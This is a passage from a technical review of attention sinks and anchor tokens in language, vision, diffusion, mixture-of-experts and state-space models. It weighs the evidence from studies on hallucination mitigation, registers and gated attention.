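A more basic difficulty is that the theory's assumptions don't hold for real text. Attention makes each hidden state depend on earlier ones, so the tokens aren't independent. They also don't share one distribution, because some of them develop massive activations. In the theory, tokens differ only in position, so a full stop halfway through a text has the same propagation probability as a noun would in its place. The theory might therefore explain why attention concentrates in some part of a text, but not why it concentrates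 on punctuation.

The empirical results don't depend on the derivation. Tang and colleagues found higher propagation probabilities in captions with hallucinations than in captions without them, for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Their method, TAME, adjusts the spread of eigenvalues while the model generates text, and they report that it lowers the percentage of hallucinated objects in several models without slowing them down. They say methods like OPERA can double or triple the running time.

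They conclude that penalising summary tokens is unnecessary. This is reasonable practical advice, since a method that needs less computation also works, but it doesn't establish whether summary tokens cause hallucinations. Changing the eigenvalues changes attention between all kinds of token, including attention to the image, so the improvement could come from any of these changes. The two groups also use "anchor" differently. Huang and colleagues studied punctuation in the generated text, whereas the strongest stripes that Tang and colleagues show are in the system prompt, which can't hold any image content.

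A related edit has since had small effects on newer models. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) splits each head's query-key matrix into simple patterns and weakens the strongest one or three in the middle layers.

| Model | CHAIR-S, original | Strongest patterns weakened | Random patterns weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
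| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.44 | 28.56 | 31.33 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.81 | 33.23 | 33.97 |
| Pixtral-12B | 34.14 | 33.81 | 34.00 |

The reduction averages 4.0% across the three models, but it is 9.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and under 2% in the other two. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was also the model Tiwari and colleagues used for their full search for good settings. The random control matches the number of patterns but not their strength, so it changes the matrix less. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the improvement to weaker habitual associations between words and images, but didn't measure attention to anchor tokens.

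### SAGE and the timing of a check

SAGE checks the description against the image whenever the model generates a comma, full stop or conjunction. It collects the nouns and adjectives generated since the last such token, then makes two maps of the image. The first shows where the punctuation mark or conjunction attends. The second uses gradients to estimate which regions most affected the model's scores for the collected words. If the maps overlap by more than half, SAGE strengthens the existing attention to the image. Otherwise, it spreads that attention more widely.

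On LLaVA-1.5, this gave a CHAIR-S of 21.3, compared with 45.2 for OPERA and 25.7 for the best rival method. On a second benchmark, the descriptions also mentioned more of the objects present (57.2%, against 52.6% for the best rival), so the improvement didn't come simply from describing less. Shukla and Kira say their method beats all competitors on all five models, but in their own table a rival does slightly better on CHAIR-S for MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL-7B.

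They also ran two controls. One made the check every ten tokens regardless of punctuation, and the other left out the gradient map.

| Model | Full SAGE | Check every ten tokens | No gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.3 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Shikra | 24.3 | 41.3 | 50.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 23.8 | 39.9 | 49.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 25.7 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.1 | 34.6 | 38.3 |

The timing of the checks clearly matters, but punctuation marks also end phrases, so the benefit may come from checking at the end of a phrase rather than at a sink token. A check every ten tokens can fall between "red" and "car", before the description names an object to look for. Checking at phrase boundaries without punctuation or a conjunction would show whether sink tokens have any special role. When SAGE intervened at the same tokens without the gradient map, it did worse than OPERA on all five models,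 so most of the benefit depends on using the map to check the image independently.

Some details would make the method hard to reproduce. In the main text, a factor above 1 strengthens attention and a factor below 1 spreads it, but the appendix lists values below 1 for the first factor and above 1 for the second. Shukla and Kira also tested each adjustment alone by setting the other factor to zero. As written, that would remove the attention to the image at those moments instead of leaving it unchanged, which may be why these versions scored so badly (about 55 to 59 on LLaVA-1.5).

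### Whether anchor tokens are the cause

OPERA can reduce hallucination by selecting different words, TAME by changing attention throughout the model, and SAGE by changing attention to the image. These interventions don't isolate the effect of the summary tokens, because none of them removes the information held at a full stop while keeping the rest of the description the same.

Zohrabi and colleagues reduced hallucination further by training a small classifier to judge whether each object in a description was really in the photograph. The classifier used the model's attention and confidence, the word's position and how often the object recurred. Every 20 tokens, beam search kept the partial description with the best score. This method doesn't change attention or look for columns. The table shows CHAIR-S. Its OPERA figures come from the OPERA paper, which used a different sample of photographs.

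| Model | Beam search | OPERA | Beam search with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0 | 44.6 | 25.2 |
| Shikra | 44.2 | 36.2 | 19.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.6 | 26.2 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.8 | – | 15.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 34.6 | – | 15.0 |

The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled descriptions, which OPERA doesn't need. But it still reached 26.4 on LLaVA-1.5 without the detailed attention features. Choosing well among a model's own candidate descriptions is evidently enough to remove many errors. OPERA may work for the same reason, with its column score serving as a rough warning sign.

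Some causal evidence concerns other parts of the model. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) identified attention heads whose removal made hallucinated words much less likely. These heads weighted text over the image even more heavily than other heads did, and their attention maps closely resembled those of the language model LLaVA was built from. Text therefore seems to contribute to the errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether its influence comes from full stops or from ordinary words like "road".

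In *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "anchors" to mean regions of the image, and propose a cause of hallucination that involves no text tokens. They found that LLaVA-1.5 attends to the relevant part of the image in its middle layers, but that in the last layers its attention drifts back towards irrelevant regions that some heads had favoured in the first layer.

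Weakening a sink also doesn't necessarily reduce hallucination. The mask change by Zhu and colleagues made the beginning token a less dominant sink, but accuracy on POPE rose only from 88.1% to 89.3% in Qwen3-VL-8B. In Gemma-3-12B it fell slightly, from 85.1% to 84.7%. This is limited evidence about summary tokens, because the beginning token isn't part of the generated text and POPE asks only whether an object is present.

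Activation patching could directly test the hypothesis of Huang and colleagues. In a description where the model mentions a road and then wrongly adds cars, a researcher could keep every word but replace the keys and values at the full stop after the road sentence with those from a sentence about something else. If "cars" becomes much less likely, and the same replacement at a neighbouring word has less effect, the full stop contributed to the error. If nothing changes, the model may be getting the association directly from the word "road".

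## How common the pattern is across architectures

Most of the models discussed so far use a causal mask, softmax attention and one feed-forward network per layer. Models that differ in one of these respects help show which parts of the pattern depend on that feature. Attraction appears in nearly all of them, but researchers have tested for aggregation much less often.

### BERT reads in both directions

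BERT's input starts with a classification token, and a separator token follows each of its two passages. BERT has no causal mask, so its classification token, unlike the beginning token of a Llama model, can hold information about the words after it.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) measured attention in all 144 of BERT's heads on 1,000 Wikipedia segments. Early layers attended most to the classification token, middle layers to the separators, and the deepest layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of all attention. Most segments had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would have given the separators about 1.6%.

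Clark and colleagues found evidence against an explanation much like the anchor-token account, four years before the term existed. Under that explanation, the separator gathers information about its passage for other heads to read, so separators should attend broadly to the passage. Instead, they gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to separators were also very small, so small changes in that attention would hardly have affected BERT's output.

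One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 86.8% of the time. In this head, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. This suggests, as Clark and colleagues concluded, that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply.

The classification token is a better candidate for aggregation. In the last layer its attention has an entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. BERT's training used this token's final state to predict whether the second passage really followed the first, so the state needs information about both. But other tokens attend to the classification token mainly in the early layers, and its own attention is broadest in the last layer, when no later layer can use the result. In the anchor-token account, the token gathers information first and other tokens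 attend to it afterward.

### Background patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually adds a classification token and has no causal mask. These models provide the best evidence that the same token can both attract attention and gather information.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied DINOv2, a Meta model that learns from images without labels. In its largest version, the final hidden states of most patches had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm patches began to stand out around layer 15 of 40. They usually looked much like their neighbours, as patches of plain background do, and they showed up as bright spots in the attention maps.

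To find out what these patches held, Darcet and colleagues picked one token per image and trained a linear classifier on it.

| What the classifier had to identify | Classification token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the image (ImageNet) | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 87.3% | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car | 91.5% | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| The patch's own position | – | 41.7% | 22.8% |

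A patch of sky can't reveal the type of an aircraft unless information from other patches has reached it. The high-norm patches had also lost some information about themselves, including their position. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the ImageNet test and added other models. It counted the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers.

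| Model | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest version | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| DINOv2, small version | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The small DINOv2 has no real outliers. Its top 2% are the upper end of an ordinary range, so we would expect little difference. PVT-b2, which reduces image resolution in stages, reverses the pattern. Its high-norm tokens predicted their position with 100% accuracy, which could simply mean they always occur in the same place.

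Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that some patches in the large DINOv2 (one size below the largest versions) dominated the attention map without having an unusual norm. The classifier results therefore apply to high-norm patches and not necessarily to every patch that attracts attention.

### Registers

Darcet and colleagues then added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input during training so that the models could store this information there instead. The high-norm patches disappeared, and DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method that finds objects from the patches' hidden states improved much more, from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark, although its score fell slightly with OpenCLIP.

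In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in an OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in a feed-forward network. The classification token attended strongly to these outliers. Without retraining the model, they could move an outlier to a patch of their choice by copying these neurons' highest activation there and setting it to zero elsewhere, and the attention moved with it.

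They also moved the outliers out of the image and onto an added token that started as a vector of zeros. In DINOv2, a classifier trained on this token alone reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a patch at the centre of the image and 85.6% for the classification token. Because the added token started with no content, all its information about the image must have come through attention. This is the clearest case of a token that both attracts attention and aggregates information.

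It is less clear whether the models need the information these tokens hold. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced each register's state with its average over many images, the largest model's accuracy didn't drop. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on the classification token and the average patch, and adding the registers changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The registers may hold much the same information as the classification token.

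Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, report a large effect instead. They used a sparse autoencoder to break hidden states down into features, then removed the five most active ones. Removing them from the registers reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered outputs by 48%, compared with 0.3% for high-norm patches. But they used the small DINOv2, which has no real outliers, so the comparison is weak evidence about high-norm patches. Removing the five least active register features also reduced similarity by 47%, so much of the effect may have come from replacing the registers with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction.

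A simpler test in the same paper avoids that problem. Replacing one of the four registers with its average had almost no effect, but replacing two reduced the similarity by about half. This conflicts with the result from Sun, Chen and colleagues, though they measured classification accuracy in the largest model, while Varma and colleagues measured changes in the hidden states of the smallest model.

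Some designers now deliberately use registers to aggregate information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds them to each image in a sequence to collect global information and exchange it between images.

### Experts that create the sinks

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In ordinary language models, a feed-forward network creates the massive activations that lead to attention sinks. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that a handful of experts create these activations in mixture-of-experts models.

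Qwen3-30B-A3B has three such experts among 6,144, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. The router gives them exceptionally high scores for the first token, and together they make a few of that token's activations massive. Disabling the three experts eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by about 90%. The table shows the effect on performance in three models.

| Model | Experts disabled | Average of nine tests | GSM8K | Perplexity |
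|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 89.6% → 42.4% | 8.7 → 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 37.8% → 9.8% | 6.3 → 10.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 57.3% → 24.3% | 3.8 → 6.2 |

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen experts made almost no difference. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 solved 80% of the problems from a mathematics competition before the targeted experts were disabled and none afterwards. On another set of maths problems, it repeated itself in nearly every answer until it reached its output limit.

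These models clearly depend on the experts, but the experiment removes together the massive activations, the sinks and anything else the experts contribute. It also covers only how tokens attract attention, because the first token of a causal model can't summarise the text.

### Sinks that move in diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of mask tokens and fills them in over many steps. At each step, every token can attend to every other, including those to its right. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports sinks in three such models, often in the middle or at the end of the text. In LLaDA-8B, a sink typically stayed in one place for several steps and then vanished or moved right. In Dream-7B, sinks moved from right to left, while in MMaDA-8B they mostly stayed in place.

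In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the average position of the sinks throughout generation. The position hardly changed in the autoregressive models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but its variance was orders of magnitude larger in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. Wu and Summa observed that the most-attended tokens in image generators also change from step to step.

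In 30 texts generated by LLaDA, line breaks made up 37% of the sinks, mask tokens another 37% and full stops 5%. Rulli and colleagues don't report how common these tokens were in the text. Mask tokens fill about half of an answer on average while the model is generating it, so their share of the sinks may only reflect how common they are. The definition of a sink is also unclear. As printed, it requires a token's average attention weight to exceed the other tokens' average by 3, but a weight can't exceed 1. Rulli and colleagues may have used sums or percentages.

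They then tested how much the models depend on their sinks by finding the strongest sinks in every head at one step and blocking attention to them at the next. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with Llama-3.1-8B for comparison.

| Sinks blocked | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | MMaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 82% | 54% | 85% |
| 1 | 75% | 79% | 53% | 2% |
| 5 | 73% | 78% | 54% | 2% |
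| 10 | 55% | 75% | 37% | 1% |

Rulli and colleagues report that blocking one sink reduces performance by less than 1% for all three diffusion models, but their table shows Dream losing three points. That is still far less than Llama loses. They suggest that a diffusion model can direct its attention elsewhere, and that it fills in only the tokens it predicts with the most confidence, so it can leave positions disrupted by the missing sink until later. The method may also have missed some sinks, because it chooses which position to block at one step, and the sink may have moved by the next.

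In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a moving sink doesn't contain a summary. In LLaDA, the value vectors of sinks had an average length of 2.36, compared with 7.60 for other tokens, and Dream was similar. They also trained diffusion models with an extra token that every other token could attend to but that could attend only to itself, so it couldn't gather information from the others. The models' average scores on eight tests are as follows.

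| Model | Unmodified | Extra token | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, adapted from Qwen2.5 | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, adapted from Qwen2.5 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The extra token drew a large share of the attention and raised the average score each time, though a few scores fell. It worked about equally well at the start and end of the text. A token can evidently help a model by attracting attention, even without aggregating information.

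### The end-of-sequence token in translation

NLLB-200 has an encoder that processes the source sentence in both directions and a decoder that generates the translation while attending to the encoder's output. Mutisya and Mugane broke down the decoder's attention to the source by token type.

| Source token | Share of attention, four African languages |
|---|---|
| End-of-sequence token | 78–87% |
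| Punctuation | 2.5–3.4% |
| Language tags | 1.5–2.0% |
| Ordinary words | 9–17% |

For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, ordinary words received 17% to 20% of the attention. Mutisya and Mugane argue that, unlike sinks in ordinary language models, these sinks depend on the type of token rather than its position. Their data can't distinguish these explanations, because the end-of-sequence token is always the last token of the source. The language tag also appears in every sentence but gets only about 2%, so appearing in every sentence isn't enough to make a token a sink.

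The encoder has no causal mask, so the end-of-sequence token could hold a summary of the whole source sentence, in which case attending to it would be useful to the decoder. Mutisya and Mugane removed the token from their analysis but not from the model, so they didn't test this possibility.

### State-space and hybrid models

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size running state, which they update at each token. Hybrid models combine state-space layers with a few attention layers. Those attention layers can still develop sinks, even though the state-space layers also carry information along the text. In the two Jamba models that Gu and colleagues measured, only one layer in eight uses attention, but about 88% of the heads in those layers had a sink at the first token.

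*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* tests Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure state-space model, by applying the usual threshold of 0.3 to equivalent weights, using 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. Its 170 test texts are only 16 tokens long. At that length, the first token would score 0.21 if every token spread its attention evenly, so the threshold is much easier to meet than at 64 tokens. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) finds that a comparable "state sink" in Mamba-2 can't be traced to one unique part of the model.

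### Gates and learned biases

If heads use sinks to do nothing, a model with another way to do nothing should have weaker sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this at scale. (They are not the group that used punctuation to select blocks of text.) They multiplied each head's output by a gate:

gated output = Y × sigmoid(XW)

where Y is the head's ordinary output, X is the normalised hidden state of the attending token and W is a learned matrix. In the earlier example with "It was late", the head's output without a beginning token was (2, 2). A gate of 0.05 shrinks that to (0.1, 0.1), so the head has no need of a sink.

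Adding a gate to the attention layer cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and from 83% to 4% in one layer. Performance improved slightly. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76 and accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. Adding more experts instead lowered perplexity only to 5.96, despite using twice as many new parameters as the gate. The gate also makes the attention layer more expressive, so the gains may not come from removing the sinks. Alibaba adopted gated attention in Qwen3-Next.

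Gating doesn't help every model. In the diffusion models that Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained, gating raised the average score at 0.5 billion parameters but lowered it by almost seven points at 1.5 billion. They suspect that adding parameters made the larger pretrained model unstable.

A learned bias leaves the head's output alone and changes the softmax. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use one, and *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) includes it in all the softmax attention layers of the models it compares. Each head learns a number s, and the weight on token j becomes

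exp(scoreⱼ) / (exp(s) + sum of exp(score) over all available tokens)

The extra term works much like the learned key with a zero value vector that Gu and colleagues tested, so the weights on real tokens no longer have to sum to one. Every model in that comparison has the bias, so the comparison can't show what difference the bias makes.

### Necessity or design

BERT, vision transformers and diffusion models all develop attention sinks without a causal mask, so the mask isn't needed for tokens to attract attention. It does help determine where a sink forms and whether the sink token can encode any context.

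Models don't need anchor tokens to perform well. The gated models had almost no sink at the first token and made better predictions than the standard ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also conclude that sinks and massive activations can each be suppressed without harming language modelling. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, has no high-norm patches.

A model that has learned to use sinks can depend on them, as the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B and the mixture-of-experts models shows. Training with softmax attention favors sinks, and the rest of the network then adapts to them. Heads seem to need some way to contribute little. A heavily attended token provides one, and gates and learned biases probably work because they provide others.

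This does not show that aggregation is also accidental. A vision transformer's high-norm patches gather information about the image, whereas BERT's separators apparently gather very little information, although neither architecture prevents aggregation. The table lists what researchers have tested in each kind of model.

| Architecture | Attraction | Aggregation | Dependence on the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
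| Causal language models | Measured, strongest at the first token | Impossible at the first token; patching supports it at some commas and label words | Severe losses without the first token |
| BERT | Measured at the classification token, separators and punctuation | Attention patterns count against it at separators and suggest it at the classification token | Small gradients for attention to separators |
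| Vision transformers | Measured at background patches and registers | Classifiers find it in most models tested | Conflicting results for registers |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Measured at the first token | Impossible at the first token | Severe losses, but the test also removes massive activations |
| Diffusion language models | Measured at positions that often move | Not tested directly; short value vectors count against it | Small losses when one sink is blocked |
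| Translation (NLLB-200) | Measured at the end-of-sequence token | Possible but not tested | Not tested |
| Hybrid models (Jamba) | Measured at the first token in the attention layers | Impossible at the first token | Not tested |
| State-space models (Mamba) | Estimated from equivalent weights | Impossible at the first token | Not established |
| Models with gated attention | Almost absent at the first token | Not tested at other tokens | Slightly better performance with weaker sinks |
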